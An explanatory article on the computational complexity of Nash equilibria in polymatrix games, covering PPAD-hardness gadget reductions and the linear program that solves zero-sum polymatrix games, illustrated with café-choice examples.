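# Polynomial-time computation of equilibria in polymatrix games

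## What is a polymatrix game, and what counts as solving one quickly?

A polymatrix game models strategic choice among many players who interact only in pairs. Each player plays a separate two-player game with each of several others, must use the same strategy in all of them, and receives the sum of the payoffs. Deligkas, Igwe and colleagues (2016), in *An Empirical Study on Computing Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, used polymatrix games to model, among other things, auctions whose bidders hold private information and contests over scarce resources.

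The main computational question about these games is how fast an algorithm can find a Nash equilibrium, a choice of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. There is probably no fast algorithm for polymatrix games in general. If all the players' payoffs always add up to zero, however, linear programming (a standard optimisation method) finds an equilibrium quickly, and a few other families can also be solved quickly. Knowing which games can be solved quickly also matters in practice, since some methods for enormous games work by solving a growing sequence of small ones, and every game in the sequence needs a solver.

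### Strategies and equilibria

A finite game has n players, a finite list of actions for each player, and a payoff for every player at every combination of actions. The players choose at the same time, and each wants the highest expected payoff. A pure strategy is a single action. A mixed strategy assigns a probability to each action, so for a player with m actions it is a vector of m nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. The actions with positive probability form its support.

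Three colleagues each pick one of two cafés, North or South, for lunch. Ana gets 1 point if she ends up in the same café as Ben. Ben gets 1 point for Ana's company and 2 points for Cleo's. Cleo is avoiding Ana and gets 1 point if they end up in different cafés. No arrangement in pure strategies is stable, because Ana goes where Ben goes, Ben goes where Cleo goes (her company outweighs Ana's), and Cleo then leaves for the other café. But if each of them tosses a fair coin, both cafés are equally good for everyone and nobody gains by changing. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Nash (1950), in *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise.

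Approximate Nash equilibria are easiest to define using regret. A player's regret is the payoff of the best available strategy against the other players' current strategies, minus the player's actual payoff. Every player has zero regret at a Nash equilibrium and at most ε regret at an ε-Nash equilibrium. Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues (2022), in *Pure-Circuit*, also study a stricter notion, the ε-well-supported Nash equilibrium, in which each player gives positive probability only to actions whose payoff is within ε of the best.

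The two notions differ when a player chooses a bad action with small probability. Suppose Ben is certain to be at North, and Ana goes there with probability 0.95 and to South with probability 0.05. Her regret is 0.05, so she meets the condition for a 0.05-Nash equilibrium. But South earns her one point less than North, so she violates the well-supported condition for every ε below 1. Every ε-well-supported equilibrium is an ε-Nash equilibrium, because an average of payoffs that are each within ε of the best is also within ε of the best. At ε = 0 the two notions coincide. Terminology varies between papers, and *A Survey of PPAD-Completeness for Computing Nash Equilibria* (Goldberg, 2011) uses "ε-Nash equilibrium" for the well-supported notion.

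### Payoffs that add up over a network

The café game is a polymatrix game. We can draw it as a triangle, with a dot for each player and a line between two players whenever either one's choice affects the other's payoff. Each line has two payoff tables, one for each player it connects. On the line between Ben and Cleo, Ben's table has a 2 wherever the cafés match and a 0 elsewhere, while Cleo's has only zeros because she does not care where Ben eats.

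In general, let $A^{ij}$ be the table of payoffs to player i in the game with player j, with a row for each action of i and a column for each action of j. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are their mixed strategies and $N(i)$ is the set of i's neighbours, then player i's expected payoff is

$$u_i(x) = \sum_{j \in N(i)} x_i^T A^{ij} x_j.$$

Each term is an average of the entries of one table, weighted by how often each pair of actions occurs. When all three colleagues toss coins, Ben's payoff is 1 × ½ from Ana plus 2 × ½ from Cleo, or 1.5. The same $x_i$ appears in every term, so Ben cannot be at North for Ana and at South for Cleo. Without that restriction, the network would split into unrelated two-player games.

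The formula cannot represent payoffs that depend on three players jointly. By the definition in *Social Network Games* (2012), one player's action has the same influence on another's payoff whatever the rest do. Suppose Ana got her point only when all three colleagues were together. Ben's arrival would then add 1 to her payoff only if Cleo were already there, and no sum of a Ben term and a Cleo term can produce that dependence.

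Polymatrix games go back to Janovskaja (also spelled Yanovskaya) (1968), in *Equilibrium points in polymatrix games*. Howson (1972), in *Equilibria of Polymatrix Games*, proved constructively that an equilibrium always exists, by following paths like those used for linear complementarity problems. These problems consist of linear inequalities and a requirement that at least one quantity in each specified pair of nonnegative quantities be zero.

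The original definition had every player interact with every other. On an arbitrary network some players have many neighbours and others few, and this makes ε awkward to interpret, since players with more games tend to have larger payoffs and so larger regrets. Deligkas, Fearnley and colleagues (2014), in *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games*, therefore rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 to 1. For a player i with $d_i$ neighbours, let $U_i$ be the highest total that any action could earn if every neighbour chose most favourably, and $L_i$ the lowest total if every neighbour chose least favourably. Each entry z in i's tables becomes

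$$\frac{1}{U_i - L_i}\left(z - \frac{L_i}{d_i}\right).$$

Ben's total payoff ranges from 0 to 3, so we divide the payoffs in all his tables by 3, which turns his 1 and 2 into 1/3 and 2/3. We use the same divisor throughout because rescaling each table separately would make Ana's company worth as much to him as Cleo's.

### Why the length of the description matters

The normal form of a game lists every player's payoff for every combination of actions. With n players and m actions each, that takes n·mⁿ numbers. The polymatrix form needs two m-by-m tables for each pair of players who interact, so it takes at most n(n−1)m² numbers.

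| Players | Actions each | Normal form | Polymatrix form |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 24 | 24 |
| 10 | 5 | 97,656,250 | 2,250 |
| 11 | 5 | 537,109,375 | 2,750 |
| 30 | 2 | 32,212,254,720 | 3,480 |

For the three colleagues, the polymatrix description is no shorter than the normal form. With ten players, the normal form is more than 40,000 times as long. Game theorists call a description succinct if it is much shorter than the normal form.

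In complexity theory, an algorithm is usually called fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of its input. This requirement is stricter when the same game has a shorter description. For example, a brute-force search for an equilibrium in pure strategies goes through all combinations of actions and checks whether any player would gain by switching. With 30 players and two actions each, there are about a billion combinations. The search is polynomial if the input is the normal form, which has 32 billion numbers, but exponential if the input is the polymatrix form, which has 3,480, because each further player doubles the work while adding only a couple of hundred numbers to the input. A polynomial-time algorithm for polymatrix games is unlikely to exist, because according to *Social Network Games*, deciding whether such a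 game has a pure equilibrium is NP-complete, which places it among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly.

A polynomial-time algorithm for polymatrix games therefore cannot inspect every outcome and must work directly from the tables. The payoff formula gives the expected payoff of any mixed strategy with a few matrix multiplications, however many outcomes the game has. This makes it quick to check a proposed equilibrium, although finding one may still be slow.

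### Search problems that always have a solution

Every game has an equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. Finding one is in TFNP, the class of search problems in which every instance has a solution and a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time.

Because a solution always exists, such a problem is very unlikely to be NP-hard. Goldberg presents Megiddo's argument for this. Suppose a fast procedure could turn any logical formula into a game, and any equilibrium of that game showed either how to satisfy the formula or that it can't be satisfied. Then every unsatisfiable formula would have a short certificate of unsatisfiability, namely an equilibrium of its game. That would mean NP = co-NP, which most theorists consider almost as unlikely as P = NP. Researchers therefore classify equilibrium problems using other classes, which group problems by the reason a solution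 must exist.

PPAD consists of the TFNP problems that can be translated into a puzzle called End-of-the-Line. The puzzle can be pictured as a building with one-way corridors, where each room has at most one corridor leading in and at most one leading out. A visitor starts in a room with a way out but no way in, and must find any other room where a line of corridors begins or ends. Such a room must exist, because with finitely many rooms the line from the first room must either end or loop back, and a loop would give some room one entrance too many. The visitor has no floor plan, only a short program that computes the next and previous rooms from a room number. Room numbers of n bits allow up to 2ⁿ rooms, so walking the line to its end may take exponentially long. *The Complexity of Gradient Descent* (Savani, 2021) describes PPAD as the problems solved by pivoting algorithms, which follow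 such a path step by step.

PLS (polynomial local search) is the class of problems that can be posed as a search for a local minimum. There are finitely many candidates, and a polynomial-time algorithm computes the value of each and proposes another to try. The task is to find a candidate for which the proposed alternative does not have a lower value. A solution always exists because the candidate with the lowest value qualifies. Repeatedly accepting improvements eventually reaches a solution, but may take exponentially many steps.

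CLS replaces the spots with a smooth landscape inside a fence, where a ball rolls until the ground is level or the fence stops it. This is gradient descent on a bounded region, which repeatedly takes small steps in the steepest downward direction. Each step lowers the height, as in PLS. The ball stops at a fixed point, where the step rule no longer moves it, and finding such points is a problem in PPAD. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou, who defined CLS in 2011, conjectured that it was strictly smaller than the overlap of PPAD and PLS. In *The Complexity of Gradient Descent*, Fearnley, Hollender and colleagues (2020) proved that the two are equal, and that even gradient descent on a square is as hard as any problem in the overlap.

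Problem X reduces to problem Y if one fast procedure turns every instance of X into an instance of Y, and another turns any solution of the new instance back into a solution of the old one. A fast algorithm for Y then yields a fast algorithm for X, and in this sense Y is at least as hard as X. A problem is PPAD-hard if every problem in PPAD reduces to it, and PPAD-complete if it is also in PPAD. Hardness and completeness are defined the same way for PLS and CLS. Finding a Nash equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in PPAD.

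Nobody has proved that this is impossible. Goldberg concedes that PPAD-completeness is weaker evidence of difficulty than NP-hardness, partly because P = NP would make all of PPAD easy, while the converse is not known. The main reason for believing in hardness is that the program describing the corridors may be any circuit, and arbitrary circuits seem hard to analyze. Fearnley and colleagues add that a fast algorithm for all of CLS would have the strange consequence that, given one PPAD-complete puzzle and one PLS-complete puzzle, it would always solve at least one of them. All of this concerns worst cases. Goldberg, a co-author of the gradient descent result, joked in a comment reprinted in Computational Complexity's *Favorite Theorems* (2024) that the result fits the stereotype of theorists proving a problem hard while everyone else routinely solves it.

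### Exact, accurate or merely close

"Finding an equilibrium" can mean several tasks of different difficulty. The most demanding is to find an exact equilibrium, where every player has zero regret. In ordinary games with three or more players, every equilibrium may involve irrational probabilities, even when the payoffs are rational. Nash's own paper on equilibria includes a three-player poker game with this property. Polymatrix games avoid this problem because the expected payoff of each action is linear in the other players' probabilities, with no products of two players' probabilities. Once every player's support is known, the equilibrium conditions are therefore linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients. If they have a solution, they have a rational one, which linear programming can find. The difficulty is in guessing the supports, since ten players with five actions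 each have 31¹⁰ combinations of supports, roughly 820 trillion.

One can instead look for an ε-equilibrium, for any ε the user chooses, in time polynomial in the size of the game and in 1/ε. An algorithm that does this is called a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme, or FPTAS. Making ε ten times smaller might multiply the running time by ten or by a thousand, which is practical for two correct digits but not for twenty. To show that an FPTAS is unlikely to exist, it is enough to prove hardness at ε = 1/n, where n is the number of players, because an FPTAS would run in polynomial time at that ε. *The Complexity of Non-Monotone Markets* (2012) contains such a proof for well-supported equilibria of polymatrix games with two actions per player.

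The least demanding task fixes ε in advance, for example at 0.1, and requires only a running time polynomial in the size of the game. The exponent may depend on ε in any way, so a running time of n^(1/ε) would qualify, although it is n¹⁰ at ε = 0.1 and n¹⁰⁰⁰ at ε = 0.001. A method that achieves this for every fixed ε is a polynomial-time approximation scheme, or PTAS. For polymatrix games, the difficulty depends on ε. In 2014 Deligkas and colleagues gave a polynomial-time algorithm for any fixed ε above 0.5, while Rubinstein, in *Inapproximability of Nash Equilibrium* (2014), proved that the task is PPAD-complete for some small constant ε.

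An approximate equilibrium is often good enough. As Deligkas and colleagues point out in their empirical study, players usually give something up when they change strategy, and payoffs estimated from data are uncertain anyway. But strategies with small regret may not resemble those of any exact equilibrium. Goldberg reports that Etessami and Yannakakis showed this for general three-player games, where an ε-equilibrium can be as far from every exact equilibrium as two probability distributions can be from each other, even when ε is exponentially small.

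## Why is a fast algorithm for every polymatrix game unlikely?

Finding a Nash equilibrium of a polymatrix game is PPAD-complete, even for two players with many actions each or many players with two actions each. The proofs turn an instance of the End-of-the-Line problem into a game where the players' equilibrium probabilities encode a computation and give a solution to the instance.

In September 2005, Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou (2005), in *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium*, proved that finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete for games with four or more players. Two months later, Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2005), in *Three-Player Games Are Hard*, extended the result to three-player games. Chen and Deng (2006) then proved that the two-player problem is also PPAD-complete. Researchers had conjectured that it was easy, because two-player games always have equilibria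 with rational probabilities and can be approached with methods resembling linear programming. A two-player game is a polymatrix game whose network is a single edge, so Chen and Deng's theorem covers the case of few players and many actions.

*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009), the journal version of the first paper, is the main source for games with many players and two actions each. It proves hardness for graphical games in which each player has at most three neighbours. In a graphical game, a player's payoff may depend on the neighbours' joint choice, which polymatrix games do not allow. According to *Path Polymatrix Games Are PPAD-hard* (Deligkas, Fearnley and Savani, 2020), observations by Chen, Deng and Teng extend the hardness to polymatrix games.

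Completeness also requires a translation in the other direction, from games to corridor puzzles. For games in normal form, Daskalakis and colleagues divide the space of mixed strategies into tiny cells and treat each cell as a room. Van der Laan and Talman's pivoting rule leads from each cell to at most one next cell, and no two cells lead to the same one. Apart from the starting cell, the endpoints of the resulting lines are all cells in which every point is an approximate equilibrium. The problem of finding an equilibrium in a polymatrix game is also in PPAD.

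### Copying a number

If player $u$ has two actions, 0 and 1, its mixed strategy is described by one number, the probability $x_u$ of playing action 1. The hardness proofs use $x_u$ to store a value, and they use small groups of players, called gadgets, to make one player's value depend on the values of others. *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium* (2010) credits the gadget framework to Goldberg and Papadimitriou.

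The simplest useful gadget copies a number from player u to player v with the help of a go-between, w. Player w earns 1 for playing 1 when u plays 1, and earns 1 for playing 0 when v plays 1. Player v earns 1 for matching w. With rows and columns in the order 0, 1, the payoff tables are

$$A^{wu} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{wv} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{vw} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

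So w expects $x_u$ from action 1 and $x_v$ from action 0. Player v expects $x_w$ from action 1 and $1 - x_w$ from action 0. Player u earns nothing from its games with v and w.

Let $x_u$ be 0.3. If $x_v$ were 0.5, w would earn more from action 0 than from action 1, so w would play 0. Player v wants to match w and would also play 0, so $x_v$ would be 0 rather than 0.5. If $x_v$ were 0.1, w would play 1 and v would do the same, so $x_v$ would be 1 rather than 0.1.

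The same reasoning works for every value of $x_u$. If $x_v > x_u$, then w plays 0, v matches, and $x_v = 0$, which cannot be greater than $x_u$. If $x_v < x_u$, then w plays 1, v matches, and $x_v = 1$, which cannot be less than $x_u$. Every equilibrium therefore has $x_v = x_u$. When both equal 0.3, each of w's actions earns 0.3, so w can play each with probability 1/2. That makes v indifferent too, so v can play 1 with probability 0.3.

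The copy is also accurate to within ε in any ε-well-supported equilibrium with ε below 1. If $x_v$ exceeded $x_u$ by more than ε, w would have to play 0, and v would then have to play 0 as well, which is again a contradiction. The case where $x_v$ is too low is similar.

### Arithmetic, comparison and logic

Other operations require changing only what w earns for action 1. Player v's probability then equals that amount, or the nearest number between 0 and 1 if the amount lies outside that range.

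| Operation | w's expected payoff from action 1 | Resulting $x_v$ |
|---|---|---|
| Set to a constant α ≥ 0 | α | min(α, 1) |
| Scale by α ≥ 0 | $\alpha x_s$ | min($\alpha x_s$, 1) |
| Add | $x_s + x_t$ | min($x_s + x_t$, 1) |
| Subtract | $x_s - x_t$ | max($x_s - x_t$, 0) |

A single player can compare two numbers, $x_s$ and $x_t$. The player earns $x_s$ for action 1 and $x_t$ for action 0, so it chooses 1 if $x_s$ is larger and 0 if $x_t$ is larger. If the two are equal, the player may choose 1 with any probability.

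No gadget can guarantee a fixed output for ties. If one always output 1 in a tie, we could set $x_s$ to ½ and feed the output back in as $x_t$. An output below ½ would then have to be 1, an output above ½ would have to be 0, and an output of exactly ½ would have to be 1. The game would therefore have no equilibrium, contradicting Nash's theorem. The same argument rules out any other fixed output for ties if we set $x_s$ to a value different from that output.

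The table has no row for multiplying two stored numbers. The multiplication gadget of Daskalakis and colleagues gives player w a payoff when both inputs play 1. A polymatrix game cannot express this joint condition, for the same reason it could not give Ana a point only when all three colleagues were together. However, the construction does not need products. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, then "not x" is $1 - x$, "x or y" is the capped sum, and "x and y" is max($x - (1 - y)$, 0). These formulas use only the operations in the table and are enough to run any logical circuit.

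Gadgets can share players, because an input player earns nothing from the gadgets that use its number. According to *A Direct Reduction from k-Player to 2-Player Approximate Nash Equilibrium*, all the gadgets in a game work at the same time as long as no player is the output of more than one gadget. As Goldberg notes, the network of players then has essentially the same shape as the circuit it simulates.

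### From a circuit to a fixed point

If the circuit had no loops, we could easily find the equilibrium by computing the numbers one gate at a time. The difficulty comes from loops. When the output of a circuit for a function F is wired back to its input, the only consistent values are the fixed points of F, where F(x) = x. Brouwer's theorem guarantees that a continuous function from a cube to itself has a fixed point, but does not give a fast way to find one.

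Daskalakis and colleagues encode the corridor puzzle in such a function. They divide a cube into $2^{3n}$ small cubes and give each one of four colours, which determines how the function moves points there. Three of the colours move a point a tiny distance α forward, each along a different axis, and the fourth moves it back by α along all three axes. The four movements cancel only if they are mixed in equal parts, so fixed points occur only close to a corner where all four colours meet.

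The corridors become thin lines that wind through the cube without touching. The three forward colours surround each line, and the fourth fills the rest of the interior. All four meet only at the end of a line, where the three surrounding colours stop. The four colours do not meet at the known starting room, because its end lies near a corner of the big cube, where the colours of the outer layer cover it. A small circuit can compute the colour of any small cube by running the corridor program on the rooms whose lines might pass through it.

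In the game, three players hold the coordinates of a point in the cube. Gadgets convert each coordinate to binary by repeatedly comparing it with ½, subtracting ½ if it is larger, and doubling what is left. For example, 0.7 gives the digits 1, 0, 1, 1 and so on. Logic gadgets then compute the colour, and arithmetic gadgets add the corresponding movement to the coordinates and copy the result back to the original three players. The numbers are consistent only if the movement is zero, so every equilibrium reveals the end of a line.

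A tie, where a coordinate lies on the boundary between two small cubes, can produce meaningless digits. The proof therefore averages the movement over many points on a very fine grid around the original point, which smooths out the errors at the boundaries.

The number of players grows only polynomially with the size of the corridor program. But the movements are exponentially small, so this argument by itself shows hardness only for exact equilibria and for exponentially small ε. Later proofs show hardness for a constant ε. Others show that the problem remains hard when the network is a tree or even a path, or when every two-player game in the network is either zero-sum or a coordination game.

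### Folding the network into two players

The gadget network is bipartite, meaning its players split into two sides and every line joins players on opposite sides. Players who store numbers are on one side, and go-betweens such as w are on the other. A comparison player is on the go-between side, and another player on the storage side can copy its result by earning 1 for a match. We can therefore replace the whole network with a game between two representatives, Row and Column, each acting for one side.

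Suppose each side has k players with two actions each, after adding idle players if necessary. Row names one of its k clients and an action for that client, and Column does the same, so each representative has 2k actions. If Row names client i with action s and Column names client j with action t, each representative receives what its own client would earn from that pair of actions, or zero if the two clients do not interact.

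With these payoffs alone, Row might name only the most profitable client and ignore the rest. To prevent this, we number the clients on each side from 1 to k and add a game of hide-and-seek, in which Column pays Row a large amount M whenever they name clients with the same number. Let $q_j$ be the probability that Column names client j, and let $y_j(t)$ be the probability of action t given that Column names j. Row's expected payoff from naming client i with action s is

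$$M q_i + \sum_j q_j \sum_t A^{ij}_{st}\, y_j(t).$$

If all table entries lie between 0 and 1 and M is larger than k, both representatives must name every client with a probability within 1/M of 1/k. If Column named some client noticeably less often than another, Row would stop naming the client with the same number. Column could then name its own client without penalty and would do so more often, until Row had a reason to name that number again.

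The term $Mq_i$ is the same for both of client i's actions, so it does not affect the choice between them. The remaining sum is almost exactly 1/k times what the client would earn in the original network. Row therefore uses only actions within k²/M of the client's best, and so does Column. We recover each client's mixed strategy from how often the representative chooses each action when naming that client. To reach accuracy ε, we set M to k²/ε, which has only polynomially many digits even when ε is exponentially small.

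The original version by Daskalakis and colleagues used three representatives, each acting for one colour in a colouring of the network. Two are enough if the gadgets avoid multiplication. A multiplication gadget would need a payoff that depends on two clients of the same representative, who can name only one at a time.

### Why a short description does not help

A game with a compact description can still be hard to solve, as the gadget games show. A player with two actions and three neighbours needs only twelve payoff numbers, so 1,000 such players need at most 12,000, yet a network of this kind can encode a hard puzzle.

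Finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the input lists every payoff. If a network has 1,000 players on each side with two actions each, merging each side into one player gives a two-player game with 2,000 actions per player, and its normal form lists all eight million payoffs. Finding an equilibrium is still PPAD-hard for such games, so the difficulty doesn't come merely from measuring running time against a short input.

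*Some coordination problems are harder than others* (Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues, 2023) studies a simple game in which two groups with different preferences want to choose the same action as their neighbours. Some equilibria are easy to find, such as everyone choosing the same action, but finding the equilibrium with the highest total payoff is NP-hard.

### Evidence that PPAD is hard

PPAD-completeness is evidence against a fast algorithm only to the extent that PPAD itself is hard. One reason to think it is hard is that half a century of work on computing equilibria produced no polynomial-time algorithm, as Daskalakis and colleagues recount. They also note that the Lemke–Howson algorithm, a path-following method for two-player games that is usually fast in practice, takes exponentially many steps in the worst case. Another reason is a proof that any algorithm that finds a fixed point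 of a Brouwer function only by evaluating the function at chosen points needs exponentially many evaluations in the worst case. All the algorithms known at the time were of this kind.

A better algorithm would therefore have to use information from the code of the program that computes the function. Cryptography gives reasons to doubt that this is always possible. Indistinguishability obfuscation is a way of scrambling programs so that no fast procedure can tell which of two equally long programs with the same behaviour was scrambled. If it and some standard cryptographic tools exist, one can generate corridor puzzles whose programs reveal nothing useful. *TFNP in the Random Oracle Model* (Fleming, Göös and colleagues, 2026) traces this line of work, which later replaced obfuscation with assumptions closer to those behind public-key encryption.

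These results establish hardness on average, which is stronger than hardness in the worst case. They give a fast way to generate puzzles that no fast algorithm solves with more than a small probability. Since the gadget construction turns each puzzle into a game, the same assumptions give a way to generate polymatrix games that are typically hard. These games are highly contrived, so their hardness is little evidence about the games that arise in applications. It is also unknown whether the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, would be enough to make PPAD hard. Their existence is among the weakest assumptions in cryptography.

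In November 2026 Fleming and colleagues added a different kind of evidence by proving that PPAD is hard on average in the random oracle model, where everyone can query a completely random function but has no other way to learn its values. Any solver that makes polynomially many queries has a negligible chance of success, however much computation it does between them. The proof needs no unproven assumption. They also proved that PPAD ∩ PLS, the class that captures gradient descent, is hard on average in the same model.

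Earlier average-case results had all relied on a narrower class of puzzles, known as UEoPL, with a single line and a counter that rises along it. The new proof could not use these puzzles, because Fleming and colleagues also showed that polynomially many queries can solve them in the random oracle model. The new proof does not directly produce hard polymatrix games, since payoff tables cannot contain oracle calls. One could replace the oracle with an ordinary hash function and build games from the resulting puzzles, but the proof would no longer apply. Whether standard cryptographic assumptions can replace the oracle is an open question.

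*The Fine-Grained Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibrium and Free Games* (2026) conjectures a lower bound on running time for bipartite polymatrix games with m players on each side, two actions per player and at most three neighbours each. In these games, finding even a rough equilibrium, in which a small fraction of the players may play badly, would take time exponential in m, up to logarithmic factors in the exponent. The conjecture follows from two others, the PCP-for-PPAD conjecture and the exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD.

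The PCP-for-PPAD conjecture is that finding such rough equilibria is PPAD-hard. OpenAI announced a proof in October 2026, in a preprint that *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, 2026) cites. The proof uses a translation that makes the puzzles only slightly longer. The exponential-time hypothesis for PPAD is that the corridor puzzle itself takes exponential time.

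## How does linear programming solve zero-sum polymatrix games?

A polymatrix game is zero-sum if the payoffs of all its players add up to zero at every outcome. The gadget games in the hardness proofs don't have this property. For games that do, Cai, Candogan and colleagues (2016), in *Zero-sum Polymatrix Games*, gave a linear program whose optimal solutions are exactly the Nash equilibria. A linear program minimises or maximises a linear function subject to linear equations and inequalities, and known algorithms solve any such program in polynomial time.

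### The program and its proof

The variables are the players' mixed strategies $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and one extra number $w_i$ for each player. Let $u_i(s, x_{-i})$ be player i's expected payoff from action s when the others play according to x. The program is

$$\min_{x,\,w} \sum_i w_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_i \ge u_i(s, x_{-i}) \ \text{ for every player } i \text{ and action } s,$$

where each $x_i$ must consist of nonnegative numbers that add up to 1. In a polymatrix game, $u_i(s, x_{-i})$ is linear in the other players' probabilities, so all the constraints are linear.

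The constraints keep $w_i$ at or above the payoff of i's best response to the others. That payoff is in turn at least what i actually earns under x. Adding up over the players gives

$$\sum_i w_i \;\ge\; \sum_i \max_s u_i(s, x_{-i}) \;\ge\; \sum_i u_i(x) \;=\; 0.$$

The objective is therefore never negative. It equals 0 at any Nash equilibrium, and Nash's theorem guarantees that one exists. If each $w_i$ is player i's equilibrium payoff, the constraints hold because no player has a better response, and the objective is 0 because the payoffs add up to zero. Every equilibrium is therefore an optimal solution.

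Conversely, at an optimal solution the chain above starts and ends at 0, so both inequalities are equalities. Each player's best-response payoff is at least their actual payoff, and the totals over all players are equal, so the two payoffs are equal for every player. Therefore x is an equilibrium.

The program in effect minimises the players' total regret. This is generally hard in polymatrix games because the players' payoffs contain products of two players' probabilities. In a zero-sum game, these products cancel when the payoffs are added up. If the $w_i$ in an unfinished solution add up to ε, no player's regret exceeds ε.

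Cai, Candogan and colleagues also prove the result without Nash's theorem. Every linear program that minimises has a dual, a second program that maximises and has the same optimal value. Put all the payoff tables into one large matrix $R$, with a row and a column for every pair of a player and an action, and let $x$ be the list of all the players' probabilities. Then $x^T R x$ is the total payoff, which is always 0. The dual's variables are a strategy profile $z$ and a number $v_j$ for each player $j$. It maximises the sum of the $v_j$, where $v_j may not exceed any entry of $R^T z$ that belongs to player $j$. The sum is therefore at most $z^T R^T z = 0$. The original program's value is at least 0 and the dual's is at most 0, so their common value is 0. This proves that equilibria exist in these games without using a fixed-point theorem.

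With n players and m actions each, the program has n(m + 1) variables, nm payoff inequalities and n equations, plus the nonnegativity constraints on the probabilities. Ten players with five actions each give 60 variables, 50 payoff inequalities and 10 equations, and the coefficients are the 2,250 entries of the payoff tables. Solving the program doesn't require guessing the supports of the equilibrium strategies. With two players, $w_1$ depends only on $x_2$ and $w_2$ only on $x_1$, so the program splits into the two classical ones, in which each player minimises the most that the opponent can earn.

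### Three colleagues who pay each other

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo still choose between the cafés North and South, but with new preferences. Ana wants to eat with both of the others. Ben wants to eat with Cleo and away from Ana. Cleo wants to eat away from both. In each pair, exactly one person gets their way and receives one point from the other.

Let a be twice the probability that Ana goes to North, minus 1. Then a = 1 means North for certain, a = −1 means South for certain, and a = 0 means a coin toss. Define b and c in the same way for Ben and Cleo. The probability that Ana and Ben meet, minus the probability that they don't, is ab, so this is what Ana expects to receive from Ben. The three payoffs are

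$$u_{\text{Ana}} = a(b + c), \qquad u_{\text{Ben}} = b(c - a), \qquad u_{\text{Cleo}} = -c(a + b),$$

and they add up to zero.

Ana's best response is North if b + c is positive and South if it is negative, and it earns her |b + c|. The same reasoning applies to the others, so the linear program minimises

$$|b + c| + |c - a| + |a + b|.$$

The sum is 0 only if c = a and b = −a, so the equilibria are the points (a, −a, a) with a between −1 and 1. At each of these points, Ana and Cleo go to North with the same probability, and Ben goes there with one minus that probability. Everyone earns 0 and is indifferent between the two cafés.

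### What carries over from two-player games

The equilibria in the example form a line segment. The point (0, 0, 0), where everyone tosses a coin, is halfway between the equilibria (1, −1, 1) and (−1, 1, −1) and is also an equilibrium. The optimal solutions of a linear program always form a convex set, which contains the whole segment between any two of its points, so the equilibria of every zero-sum polymatrix game do too. The equilibria of other games may not form a convex set. Suppose two friends each earn 2 for meeting at North and 1 for meeting at South. Both meetings are equilibria, but the point halfway between them, where each friend tosses a coin, is not, because either friend would earn more on average by always going to North.

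In a two-player zero-sum game, either player can switch to a strategy from a different equilibrium and the result is still an equilibrium. Such strategies are called exchangeable. Cai, Candogan and colleagues give a three-player game where this fails, which is the café example with the players and actions renamed. Suppose Ana plays her strategy from (1, −1, 1) and the other two play theirs from (−1, 1, −1). At the resulting point (1, 1, −1), Ben is at North with Ana while Cleo is at South, so he loses to both of them and his payoff is −2. Moving to South would raise it to 2. The three players therefore have to agree on one equilibrium, whereas the players in a two-player zero-sum game can each compute a strategy independently.

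In a two-player zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy is a max-min strategy, one that maximises the player's worst-case payoff. This property can also fail with more players. Ana's strategy a = 1 belongs to an equilibrium, but it guarantees her only −2, her payoff if both of the others go to South, while a = 0 guarantees her 0. If Ana had a single opponent, that opponent would minimise her payoff by maximising their own. But Ben's and Cleo's payoffs also depend on each other's choices, so maximising their own payoffs need not minimise Ana's.

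Even the players' payoffs may differ between equilibria. Suppose that Ana always eats at North, and that she and Cleo no longer pay each other. Cai, Candogan and colleagues use this example with different names. The payoffs are now b for Ana, b(c − 1) for Ben and −bc for Cleo, and the program minimises b + (1 − c) + |b|. The minimum is 0, which requires c = 1 and b ≤ 0. If Ben always goes to South, the payoffs are −1, 0 and 1. If he tosses a coin, they are all 0. Ben is indifferent, but his choice moves up to one point from Ana to Cleo. Cleo's only max-min strategy is the coin toss, c = 0, but she does not play it in any equilibrium of this game.

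*On Minmax Theorems for Multiplayer Games* (Cai and Daskalakis, 2011) states that payoffs vary in this way only in degenerate games. A small random change to the payoff tables makes each player's equilibrium payoff unique. Multiple equilibria can have a more basic cause, the number of dimensions in the players' strategies. *On the Uniqueness of Nash Equilibria in Multiagent Matrix Games* (Bailey, 2024) proves that when strategies in a zero-sum polymatrix game are vectors without bounds, the equilibrium can be unique only if the dimensions of all the players' strategies add up to an even number. The café example has three dimensions, one per player, and so has a line of equilibria. This is because the matrix that turns (a, b, c) into the three players' incentives (b + c, c − a, −a − b) is skew-symmetric, which means that flipping it across its diagonal reverses every sign. A skew-symmetric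 matrix with an odd number of rows always sends some nonzero vector to zero.

### How the program became small

Bregman and Fokin (1987, 1998) found a linear program for these games with exponentially many variables and constraints. They solved it by column generation, which works with a few of the variables at a time and adds others when they would improve the solution. Daskalakis and Papadimitriou (2009), in *On a Network Generalization of the Minmax Theorem*, point out that this was not a polynomial-time algorithm, although they thought a sophisticated use of the ellipsoid method could turn it into one.

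Daskalakis and Papadimitriou's paper treats pairwise zero-sum games, where the two payoffs on every line of the network add up to zero. If the network is a star, the player in the middle can solve a small linear program that assumes each neighbour will hold her payoff down as far as possible. That assumption can fail in a triangle. In their example, a player u plays matching pennies with both v and w, a fair game in which one side wins if the coins match and the other wins if they differ. The players v and w also play each other for much higher stakes, in a game that rewards v for choosing heads. Then v would lose too much against w by responding to u, so u makes a steady profit from a fair game.

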